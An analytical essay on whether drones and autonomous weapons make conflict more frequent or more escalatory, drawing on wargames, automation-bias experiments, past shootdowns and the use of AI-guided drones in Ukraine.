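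In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) extends his argument from single shootdowns to the wider use of drones in crises. He argues that drones do not prevent war, but make conflict more frequent and less likely to escalate. In one of the book's surveys, officers were five times more likely to shoot down an Iranian-designed Shahed 129 drone than an equally threatening crewed Su-25 jet, which helps explain why clashes might become more frequent.

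In a critical review, Amer Alnajar points out that Lin-Greenberg never judges whether more frequent but less escalatory incidents add up to more or less violence overall. Lin-Greenberg concedes in the book that drones narrow the range of peaceful bargains open to rivals, but still suggests reconsidering restrictions on drone exports. Alnajar's objection is strong, because the wargames and surveys measure how people respond to a single incident, and nobody has good data on how many extra incidents drones cause. Total violence could also rise without any war. Thomas Shugart, a retired submarine officer, writes in War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident* that uncrewed systems might bring more confrontation, some of it "bloodless violence", while making it easier for states to step back.

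### Four real incidents

**Turkey and Russia, 2015.** In October 2015 Turkish jets shot down a drone that had crossed from Syria and kept flying after three warnings. Less than six weeks later, a Turkish F-16 shot down a crewed Russian Su-24 near the same border. One of the two airmen died after ejecting, and a Russian sailor died in the rescue attempt. Lin-Greenberg treats the drone as Russian and contrasts Moscow's lack of response with its reaction to losing the jet. Putin spoke of a "stab in the back", according to DW's *Russia responds to Turkish 'stab in the back'* (2015), and Russia drew up economic sanctions, sent S-400 air-defence missiles to Syria and bombed Turkish-backed rebels there.

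Russia denied that the drone was its own, which complicates the comparison with the jet, even though both incidents involved the same border and the same two governments. The Peninsula's *Turkey shoots down drone* (2015) reported that the US military said "all indications" pointed to Russia. Turkey's prime minister, quoted in The Hindu, called the drone Russian-made but said it might have belonged to the Syrian government or a Kurdish militia. If Russia was lying, the case shows how easily a state can disown a drone. If it was telling the truth, it lost nothing in October, so its reaction can't be compared with its reaction to losing the jet. Russia did not attack Turkey itself even after that loss.

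The February 2018 incident between Israel and Iran fits the theory less well. Iran lost the drone, but Israel, which had lost nothing, escalated by bombing the drone's base because it thought the drone was too small a loss to deter Iran. A drone's low cost can make its owner calmer about losing it, but it can also make the other side feel that it needs to hit something more valuable. Israel also said that the drone was armed and on its way to attack.

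The next stage of the exchange does fit the expectation that losing a crewed aircraft provokes a stronger response. After Syrian missiles brought down an F-16, Israel attacked 12 more targets and reportedly destroyed over half of Syria's air defences, although both airmen had survived. The Forge instead attributes the whole episode to moral hazard. Iran would probably not have risked a crewed aircraft against Israel's air defences, so without the drone there might have been no exchange. *Armed UAVs in conflict escalation and inter-State crisis*, a 2018 study by Woodhams and Borrie for the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that Israel struck Syrian forces again that July after another drone entered its airspace.

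Iran's destruction of an American Global Hawk in 2019 supports both readings. The drone cost about $130 million, but President Trump stressed that nobody had been in it and said a crew would have made "a big, big difference", which is almost exactly Lin-Greenberg's argument. The Forge concentrates on Iran's expectation that the shootdown would change little. The absence of a crew probably made Iran more likely to shoot and also made the American response milder. But the United States still came within an hour of bombing Iran over a drone, and another president might easily have let the strike go ahead.

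In March 2023, two Russian Su-27 fighters harassed an American MQ-9 Reaper in international airspace over the Black Sea. They dumped fuel on it, and one hit its propeller, forcing its operator to crash it into the sea. Liam Collins, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, thinks Russia took risks it would not have taken around a crewed aircraft, though he says the collision may have been a mistake. Jonathan Panter, in *Escalation in uncrewed situations*, thinks the Russians probably understood that military retaliation was unlikely.

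Some evidence counts against this reading. King's College London's *Russian harassment of NATO aircraft and escalation risk* points out that since February 2022 Russian aircraft have harassed both crewed and uncrewed NATO aircraft near Ukraine. In September 2022 a Russian Su-27 released a missile near a crewed British surveillance plane over the Black Sea, so Russian pilots may have been reckless in general. The United States responded mildly to the loss of the Reaper, as the theory predicts, but it had strong reasons to avoid fighting a nuclear-armed state during the war in Ukraine.

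None of the four incidents led to a war, but few shootdowns of crewed aircraft do either. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed all 31 people on board. The United States sent a large naval force to the area but did not strike. A fair test would compare many drone and crewed incidents between similar rivals, but states hide too many drone losses for anyone to do that properly.

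### When the drone is autonomous, the losses mount or people die

If the downed aircraft was choosing its own targets, some of the argument still applies, because its owner has nobody to mourn or rescue. But the drone in the wargames was unarmed, whereas an autonomous weapon is built to attack. Woodhams and Borrie note that most incidents up to 2018 also involved unarmed drones, and that a state may be unable to tell whether an approaching drone is armed and may assume that it is. An autonomous weapon could be even harder to warn off, because it may have no pilot to receive the message. Defenders would then have more reason to fire early.

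The owner might also value an autonomous weapon more than the players valued a Predator. Three of the four teams that lost a Predator thought Katunia could gain sensitive technology from the wreckage, but most players did not think the aircraft was sensitive enough to justify the risk of escalation. One officer said that for an extremely sensitive aircraft they could send in special forces or bomb the remains. A government may not want a rival to study the software that lets a weapon select targets, and an operation to recover or destroy the wreckage would mean sending people or missiles across the border.

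The players who showed restraint in the games also had half an hour to discuss their response. An autonomous weapon programmed to return fire, or others nearby programmed to defend it, could respond before any such discussion. Lin-Greenberg considers the effect of greater autonomy an open question, and his experiments do not address it.

Repeated losses could weaken a state's restraint even when each drone is cheap. Lin-Greenberg expects stronger retaliation once losses seriously reduce a state's ability to operate, which should happen sooner in a state with a small fleet. A state with thousands of expendable drones may take much longer to reach that point, and the state whose territory they keep entering may lose patience first. Woodhams and Borrie warn that the state being overflown may see a series of flights as crossing a limit earlier than the drones' owner intended, even if it would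 have tolerated any single flight.

The argument for restraint is weakest when the drone has killed people. Lin-Greenberg argues that attacks by drones offend a state's honour less than attacks by crewed aircraft, according to New Books Network's *Erik Lin-Greenberg, "The Remote Revolution"*. But the wargames suggest that soldiers' deaths are a powerful motive for retaliation, and drones can kill soldiers too. Between October 2023 and January 2024, Iran-backed militias attacked American forces in Iraq and Syria more than 150 times with drones, rockets and missiles, and the United States responded with occasional limited strikes. On 28 January a one-way attack drone, which explodes on its target, killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. Five days later the United States hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

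## Machine errors, misread intentions and speed

The United States took five days to retaliate for the drone attack in Jordan, which gave officials time to work out who was responsible. A mistake by an autonomous weapon could set off a much faster exchange that neither side wanted. The weapon might attack the wrong target because it malfunctions or meets conditions nobody tested it in. The victim would not know whether the attack was deliberate, and its forces, some of them perhaps also autonomous, might fire back before anyone had established what happened.

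Nobody knows of a war that started this way. The evidence comes from older air defences, experiments with decision-support systems, one wargame and an analogy with stock markets, and most of it covers only one step in the chain of events.

### Why a weapon attacks the wrong target

Software recognises a target by comparing sensor readings with a pattern that engineers wrote or derived from many examples. The comparison can fail when conditions change. If most of the examples showed tanks on dry ground in daylight, the software may miss a tank under snow or mistake a snow-covered tractor for a tank. Crews also alter their vehicles during a war, for instance by welding on cages against drones, so a weapon that worked well in spring may work badly by autumn. The Forge warns that the danger grows when armed forces deploy weapons before testing them adequately.

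An opponent can also cause errors on purpose. Jamming the radio link stops a supervisor from cancelling an attack, and jamming satellite navigation may send a weapon to search the wrong area. Spoofing means feeding a weapon a false signal. A Harpy attacks whatever emits the right kind of radar signal, so a decoy transmitter placed on a neutral ship could in principle draw an attack. Leys, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, distinguishes spoofing from what he calls the "Canadian geese problem", in which something harmless sets off a false alarm. Spoofing is arguably the worse danger in a crisis, because a third party wanting two states to fight could use it against either of them.

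Armed forces can test a weapon against bad weather, decoys and their own jammers, but not against the software in an enemy's weapons, which the enemy keeps secret and may change overnight. Suppose each side's system reacts to 20 yes-or-no conditions, such as whether a nearby vessel has changed course. One system then has about a million combinations to test, and the two together have about a trillion. Simulations can sample these combinations, but testers have to guess how the enemy's system would respond.

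Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, describe two swarms deployed close together in a crisis, each programmed to react to signs of attack within a split second. A glint of sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction could then start the shooting. Altmann and Sauer conclude that nobody can rehearse such encounters or foresee every outcome.

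### Telling a mistake from an attack

A government that has just been attacked has to judge how likely it is that the attack was a mistake. Suppose that on an ordinary day a rival's weapons are as likely to attack by mistake as deliberately, so an attack has a 50% chance of being deliberate. If a crisis makes a deliberate attack ten times as likely and, because more weapons are deployed, a mistaken one twice as likely, that chance rises to 10 in 12, or 83%. Even a government that reasoned perfectly would therefore be much more likely to mistake a malfunction for aggression during a crisis, when the consequences are worst.

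The USS *Vincennes*'s 1988 attack on an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, involved both a misidentification and a dispute about intent. The ship's Aegis system was automated, but people decided to fire. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the airliner was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor, but the crew misread the Aegis data and concluded that it was descending at the speed of a fighter. Captain Will Rogers ordered the launch of two missiles when the airliner was nine miles away.

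The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Admiral William Crowe, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, said that Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the battle. An airliner that did not answer the ship's radio warnings could hardly provide that evidence.

Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* describes how a mix-up over track numbers made things worse. The Aegis computer had begun tracking the airliner under a different number and had reassigned its old one, 4474, to an American jet over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, meaning the airliner, he heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was correct for the jet.

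Writers disagree about what failed. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the first leaked findings blamed the sailors for misreading the radar data under pressure. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also treat it as a case of people rejecting a machine's correct output. The Forge writes that Aegis itself misidentified the airliner, which conflicts with the investigation. Both the crew and the system seem to have contributed to the error, since the radar data was right but the system made it easy to ask about the wrong aircraft.

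Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, looks at how armed forces buy and develop their software. One case is the USS *John McCain*, which hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The US Navy first blamed the crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with the ship's navigation software.

It also took a long time to establish what had happened. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) is dated 28 July, 25 days after the airliner went down. The investigators could examine the ship and its crew, but an autonomous weapon that destroyed itself in the attack would leave much less evidence. The findings did not settle the dispute either. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the United States had apologised and would offer compensation, but Iranian leaders bring up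 the attack decades later.

The Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, failed in a different way during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. One battery mistook a British Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and shot it down, killing both crew members. Less than two weeks later another Patriot shot down a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot. CNAS (2017) describes the Patriot as highly automated. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, trace the deaths to errors in its automated tracking and its system for telling friend from foe, combined with an established practice of relying on the automated settings. Unlike the *Vincennes* crew, who had correct information and did not use it properly, the Patriot crews trusted wrong information too much. Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications* uses the Patriot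 case to argue that automation can reduce human error and still introduce new kinds of mistake.

The Patriot's victims were allies, so nobody retaliated. The Forge cites Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020 as a case where errors did lead to escalation. It argues that Azerbaijani drone crews, who saw the ground through a narrow camera view, made mistakes in civilian areas that provoked retaliatory strikes on towns. This is hard to verify because both sides also fired rockets and artillery at towns, and those attacks had nothing to do with what drone crews could see.

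### Experiments on automation bias

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes the best-known experiment on automation bias, in which the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 student volunteers use a basic flight simulator. Half had an automated aid that monitored the aircraft and made recommendations, and the other half relied on the instruments. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. Some of its users missed events that it failed to point out (errors of omission), and some followed its wrong advice even though their training and fully accurate instruments contradicted it (errors of commission). The students without an aid did far better on the events where the aid failed.

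*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a NASA report on the same research, found that the aid still modestly improved performance on the other events. Suppose an aid raises accuracy by 2 percentage points when it works and lowers it by 40 when it fails. People would do better with it overall as long as it failed less than one time in 21. A commander might reasonably adopt such an aid, but its rare failures could start an unwanted exchange of fire.

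Horowitz and Kahn tested automation bias in a military setting with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they completed ten harder ones in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether its source had been extensively tested or was still being tested.

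Respondents changed their answers 23% of the time. Among those who received AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer. This rose to 25% for people with somewhat more and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it. However, respondents got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, so changing an answer is not always a sign of bias.

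Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university, using the easier rounds, in which respondents could check the AI's advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
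| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8% | 18% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of all trials counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The predicted chances take account of practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, so the cadets' greater skill does not seem to explain the whole difference. Training may well help, although the public survey took place in 2022, before many people had used chatbots.

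The number of trials in the last row of the table is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the row seems to include many people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. This casts doubt on Kahn and colleagues' interpretation of the row as distrust of AI, which they find to be much more common than automation bias. They acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

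These experiments concern decision-support systems. Nobody approves each attack by an autonomous weapon, so automation bias would matter in other ways, since a supervisor might fail to stop a mistaken attack or officers on the other side might believe a false report from their own sensors. People who are only monitoring a system are bad at noticing rare errors, so supervision is a poor safeguard when little goes wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more monitoring errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Making a weapon more reliable could therefore make its supervisor less likely to catch the mistakes that remain.

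### Flash wars and the 2010 stock market crash

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who now works at CNAS, is the best-known proponent of the idea of a "flash war". In an interview with 80,000 Hours he described it as a series of interactions so fast that people struggle to control the escalation. He takes the idea from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and then recovered most of their losses. Altmann and Sauer, who make the same comparison, write that computerised high-frequency trading played an essential part in the crash. Circuit breakers, rules that suspend trading when prices move too fast, helped stop the fall. A five-second pause in the main futures market was enough for prices to steady.

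Altmann and Sauer also give a less familiar example from April 2011, when the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million. One seller's software set its price just below a second seller's, while the second seller's software set its price about 27% above the first's. Each round of updates therefore raised both prices by about a quarter, until a person noticed. Neither program was faulty, and each made some sense by itself.

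Scharre pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that battlefields, unlike markets, have no circuit breakers. A stock exchange can suspend all trading because traders accept its rules, but Altmann and Sauer note that no authority can halt fighting between rival states in this way. Cold War officers had at least a few minutes to check false nuclear alarms, while a clash between two swarms might leave officers only seconds. Money lost in a crash can also return when prices recover, but the loss of a ship is permanent. On the other hand, a computer can place thousands of orders at almost no cost, whereas every missile fired depletes a limited supply.

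### A simple model of an exchange of fire

A simple model separates the effect of speed from the effect of how strongly each side responds. Suppose two groups of weapons fire only when fired upon, and each exchange multiplies the amount of fire by a fixed response ratio *r*. After *n* exchanges, the amount of fire is *r*ⁿ times the initial amount.

| Response ratio | Time per exchange | Time for 15 exchanges | Fire after 15 exchanges |
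|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 seconds | 30 seconds | about 438 times the start |
| 1.5 | 2 hours | 30 hours | about 438 times the start |
| 0.8 | 2 seconds | 30 seconds | about 1/28 of the start |

Whether the firing grows or dies out depends on the response ratio, while its speed determines whether anybody can intervene. If each exchange takes two hours, leaders have more than a day to telephone each other. At a response ratio of 0.8, the firing dies out by itself at any speed, and one stray shot leads to about five shots in total.

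One side can sometimes calm the exchange on its own. When the two sides have different ratios, the fire grows over a full round only if the product of the ratios is greater than 1. A side that answers every two shots with one has a ratio of 0.5. That is enough to calm an opponent with a ratio of 1.5, because 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, but not an opponent with a ratio of 2.4, because the product is then 1.2. The textbook sellers had the same problem, because one seller's slight undercutting could not offset the other's large markup.

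According to an excerpt from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, having a person in the loop may only delay escalation unless all sides can halt it. In the model, one side can end the exchange by ceasing fire, since the other side's weapons fire only in response. But a commander who thinks the attack is deliberate will expect the enemy to keep firing and has little reason to stop. The difficulty of telling a mistake from a deliberate attack therefore also makes a fast exchange harder to end.

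Ammunition limits how far the shooting can escalate. Starting from one shot with a ratio of 1.5, the two sides would need about 1,300 shots to complete 15 exchanges. If they had 200 between them, they would run out after about 22 seconds, but by then the two states would already be in a serious crisis.

Distance slows combat too. A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers only 100 metres in two seconds, so the fastest exchanges would require opposing weapons to be very close together. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second takes nearly three minutes to reach a ship 50 kilometres away. That gives people some time to intervene if the ship's weapons respond only to a hit, but not if they fire as soon as they detect a launch. The danger of a flash war is therefore greatest where opposing forces operate close together, or where their weapons respond to signs of an attack before it lands.

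### RAND's wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, includes a wargame set in a future East Asia. China played against the United States and its allies Japan and South Korea, and all four had large numbers of AI and autonomous systems. The Japanese Sasakawa Peace Foundation gives a move-by-move account of the game.

China declared that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from an AI decision-support system. The attack had little effect because the carrier was not modern enough to depend on the system. Japan and the United States then held exercises near the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to full autonomy, but China only watched.

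China's AI next recommended using a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of this, and the blockade failed. China turned to submarine attacks on shipping and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down their autonomous aircraft. Japan and the United States decided this was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China launched a large missile attack on their fleets, which withdrew after suffering damage and casualties. The game ended with the American side considering an attack on China's carriers.

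Autonomy mattered at several points. Players changed the autonomy settings of their weapons to signal resolve, but China did not react to the exercises, which suggests that such signals are easy to miss. The Americans did not understand the reasoning behind the blockade. Attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft probably seemed low-risk to China, but they led to the sinking of a crewed submarine.

RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account better supports misread intentions as the cause, because people chose the most serious steps, including sinking the submarine. None of the moves it describes resembles a flash war, in which machines return fire before anyone can stop them. RAND rightly calls its report exploratory, because it ran no matching game without AI to test whether the same players would have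 escalated as far with crewed forces. The players also had to imagine how autonomous weapons would behave, and their assumptions partly shaped the outcome.

RAND's analysis suggests that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines are on the front line, and most likely when machines make the decisions and people are on the front line. In the wargame, Japan and the United States were closer to the first arrangement and China to the second. However, the safer arrangement left Japan and the United States reacting to China's moves. A government that wanted to avoid that position might hand more decisions to machines even if it understood the risk of escalation.

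### Could machines make escalation less likely?

Some of the fear rests on comparing machines with an ideal human operator. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that tired, angry or poorly trained people make fatal mistakes, which algorithms might reduce. The *Vincennes* crew would probably have done better to act on the radar data. The Forge argues, however, that how often errors occur matters less than how severe they are and how many go undetected.

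Human and software errors also spread differently. Suppose each of 100 ships has a 1% chance of firing by mistake in a tense hour because its crew misjudges the situation. If the crews err independently, the average is one mistaken attack. Now suppose software controls all 100 ships, and there is a 0.5% chance that a shared fault makes them all fire together. The average number of mistaken attacks falls by half, but every mistake now involves all 100 ships. A government might believe that one ship fired by accident, but it would probably interpret an attack by 100 as the start of a war.

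Machines could also be more restrained than people. Unlike a frightened crew, an autonomous weapon has no life to protect, so its owner can program it to absorb the first shot and wait for confirmation, which would keep the response ratio low. But owners may not want such restraint if the first side to fire can destroy the other's swarm. Altmann and Sauer quote Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, who said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal authority to machines except where events move faster than people can react. He added that it might have to reconsider if a rival was more willing to delegate that authority.

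*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that armed forces want weapons that work, test them strictly and dislike giving up control. It describes the difficulty of validating AI in critical systems as a key obstacle to US military adoption. This caution should prevent many careless deployments in peacetime. It offers less protection in war, when commanders may need a weapon before testing is finished, and the Patriot deaths show that even long development can leave dangerous faults. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* predicts that people will remain central to decisions in a crisis, and that the risk of escalation will be greater once fighting has begun and neither side understands the other's algorithms.

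Finally, a government whose weapon attacks by mistake can say that it malfunctioned, which lets the government back down without admitting aggression and gives the victim a reason not to retaliate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an agreement on autonomous incidents, which could give states a channel for such explanations. However, a government that attacked on purpose could offer the same excuse, and Iran did not accept the American explanation in 1988 even with an apology and an offer of compensation. If automated weapons are already returning fire, an explanation by telephone ten minutes later may come after most of the damage is done.

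## What current wars and border incidents show

Recent wars provide a partial test of these arguments. Drones played a large part in the war in Ukraine, the May 2025 clash between India and Pakistan, and the 2026 US-Israeli war on Iran. In most of the drone attacks, a person chose the target. The best evidence about weapons that choose their own targets comes from Ukraine, where jamming gives both armies a strong reason to build them.

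### How a drone finishes an attack without its pilot

Most small attack drones in Ukraine are remotely piloted. The pilot watches video from the drone's camera and steers by radio. The radio link is at its worst just before impact, because a tank may carry its own jammer, while the pilot is often many kilometres away, and radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the jammer and the pilot's transmitter are equally powerful, a drone 9 kilometres from the pilot and 1 kilometre from the tank receives the jamming 81 times as strongly as the pilot's commands. When the drone is 500 metres from the tank, the jamming is about 360 times as strong. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends.

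Terminal guidance gets around this by moving the last part of the steering onto the drone:

1. The pilot flies until the target appears on the screen, then marks it.
2. Software on the drone records what the target looks like and finds it again in each new video frame.
3. If the target drifts to the left of the frame, the drone turns left. It repeats this correction until it hits.

WhoWhatWhy describes a test in which The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, used an old Lada as the target. When the operator locked onto the car, a green marker turned red and the drone dived by itself. The operator took back control just before impact, which saved the car for the next test. In battle, the jamming that makes this automatic guidance necessary would also stop an operator from taking back control. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the software covers the last 100 to 1,000 metres. A drone flying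 at 25 metres a second takes 20 seconds to cover 500 metres, and with its link jammed, nobody could call off the attack if a child walked up to the target in that time.

Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person selected the target, but it still has considerable military value. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts the hit rate of manually flown drones at 10–20% and that of drones with autonomous navigation at 70–80%, so that one or two drones can do the work of eight or nine. Operators can learn to use the automatic functions in 30 minutes to a day. The study is based on interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers, who have an interest in reporting favorable figures.

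### How widely Russia and Ukraine use AI drones

Nobody has published a reliable count of attacks by autonomous weapons in Ukraine. Ukraine built nearly two million drones in 2024, and Breaking Defense reports that only 10,000 of those it ordered that year definitely used AI guidance, about half of one percent. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *Defence Forces of Ukraine have struck more than 1 million enemy targets* (2026), reports more than a million verified drone strikes in roughly the first half of 2026, over 200,000 of them in June. That total includes every kind of drone, and the ministry verified the strikes itself.

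The Hornet is an American-made loitering munition with a range of more than 200 kilometres. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, cites a defence source who said that Ukraine had used over 10,000 of them in three months and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting. That is about as many as all the AI drones Ukraine was known to have ordered in 2024. Hornets were still a small part of the drone war. If Ukraine's drone units kept up their June rate, they made about 600,000 strikes in those three months, and Hornets would account for less than 2% of them even if every one hit a target.

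"AI guidance and targeting" could mean that the Hornet finds its own target or that it follows one a person has marked. Most claims about the war have the same ambiguity. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, SIPRI researcher Alexander Blanchard writes that autonomous weapons cause daily casualties in Ukraine. But developers and analysts interviewed for Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* said in spring 2026 that weapons able to navigate, find, select and strike without a pilot did not yet exist. Part of the disagreement is about whether a drone that completes an attack alone counts as autonomous. One interviewee, a drone developer in Ukraine's National Guard, said, however, that both sides already had the full capability but seldom used it.

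| System | What a person chooses | What the software does | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small drone with terminal guidance | The individual target | Steers the last stretch | No |
| Long-range drone on a preset route | The coordinates | Navigates | No |
| Ukrainian three-drone swarm | The search zone and each target | Decides when each bomber attacks | No |
| Hornet | Not clear from public accounts | Detects, tracks and attacks | Possibly |
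| Russian Molniya with AI targeting | The site | Picks an object at the site | Yes |

*Ukraine experiments with small groups of low-contact, high-autonomy drones* describes the swarm in the table. A reconnaissance drone sends back video, and an operator orders strikes on targets marked in it and can abort them. Two bomber drones coordinate which attacks and when, based on their distance, batteries and remaining bombs.

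Drones are clearly becoming more autonomous, though it is unclear how many autonomous ones are in use. In mid-2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* described drones that still needed an operator to identify the target. By March 2026, a Ukrainian brigade said the Bumblebee drone could pick out a particular target, lock on and hit it with or without a pilot, even under jamming, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026). In June, Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, found that people still flew most drones to the target by hand, and thought armies would hardly want full autonomy even if it was technically possible, but Russia was already testing it.

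Doubt about accuracy is one reason for reluctance. A Ukrainian officer told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that good pilots could see, although developers had trained the software on footage of Russian tanks in fields. A German supplier said its software identified Russian vehicles with over 80% certainty. That figure is the software's confidence in its answer, which may be quite different from how often the answer is right. Russia has also tried to confuse such software, such as by repainting aircraft and laying tyres on them after Ukrainian drones attacked its bombers in June 2025.

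### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Three days earlier, Костенко (2026) had reported in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* that a Ukrainian radio specialist known as "Flash" claimed Russia was using large numbers of autonomous Molniya drones there.

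Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The New York Times, explains why Ukrainian experts think the drone chose its own target. It flew in a group of about six drones that transmitted no radio signals and had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. They carried Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so investigators could examine its stored terrain images and code listing the kinds of object the drone would attack. They concluded that an operator had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where the software was to look for propane tanks.

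The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the incident the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

All of this evidence comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in publicising Russian atrocities, and the Times did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Its reporters did see two similar drones with the computers inside. The lack of an antenna is hard to explain if a person was steering, so Ukraine's account of how the drone worked is probably right.

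The drone's autonomy explains less about the deaths than the headlines suggested. A person decided to attack a petrol station in a city, and a remotely piloted drone sent there might have killed the same people. The immediate cause seems to have been poor navigation around an obstacle rather than mistaken identity. The investigators' success also depended on Russia leaving the drone's computer unencrypted. CSIS reports that Ukraine encrypts its drone software to stop Russia from copying it. If both sides encrypted their software, a government trying to tell whether a machine or a person had picked a target would learn much less from the wreckage.

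Ukrainian forces are also testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently, according to Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, cited by Meduza. President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*. On 2 December 2026 Russia struck Kyiv with drones that use autonomous guidance. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, adds that some Russian designs can also find, select and strike targets without an operator, but does not say that the drones over Kyiv did so. She cites analysts who think Russia has been sending jet-powered drones in daylight, when they are less effective, to calibrate their cameras and targeting software for later attacks.

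### Whether autonomy started or widened the war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has been the main reason for developing autonomous drone guidance, but the technology did not cause the war. Russia invaded in February 2022, and Kryzhanivska dates work on these systems to 2023. The Ukrainian officers and officials whom CSIS interviewed want machines to replace soldiers because Russia has far more soldiers, and jamming has made the radio link the weakest part of every drone.

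Drones have helped to widen the war, however. While the United States still barred Ukraine from firing American missiles deep into Russia, Ukraine used long-range drones to hit refineries, depots and airfields there. Russia has also expanded its attacks. Ukrinform's *British intelligence* (2026) gives a British estimate that Russia launched about 55,000 one-way attack drones in 2025, five times as many as in 2024. Most long-range drones on both sides appear to fly to places that people selected in advance. A Russian security source quoted by the news agency Tass, and cited by Rozouvan, said that most Ukrainian drones follow programmed routes but that people still control some of those aimed at the most valuable targets. Drones therefore widened the war mainly through cheap long-range navigation, and target selection by software is a recent addition.

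This war could also discourage others. The Carnegie Endowment lists the growing difficulty of manoeuvre among the main military trends. If cheap drones make it hard for anyone to advance, a government hoping for a quick conquest has less to gain from attacking, which works against the effect of cheaper force. But a war already under way may last longer, since neither side can win quickly.

### Drones over NATO territory

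During a large attack on Ukraine on the night of 9–10 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones crossed into Poland. Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s shot down up to four of them. This was the first time since the invasion that NATO aircraft had fired on Russian drones over allied territory. Many of the drones were Gerberas, cheap foam and plywood decoys that Russia uses to distract air defences. Nobody died. A house in Wyryki suffered the worst damage, and the Polish press later reported that a missile from a Polish F-16 had probably hit it.

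The drones followed routes that somebody had entered before launch, so they were not autonomous weapons. The dispute is over whether that person intended them to reach Poland. Russia said it had not planned to hit anything there, and Belarus said jamming had sent the drones off course. President Trump suggested it could have been a mistake, but Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, rejected that idea.

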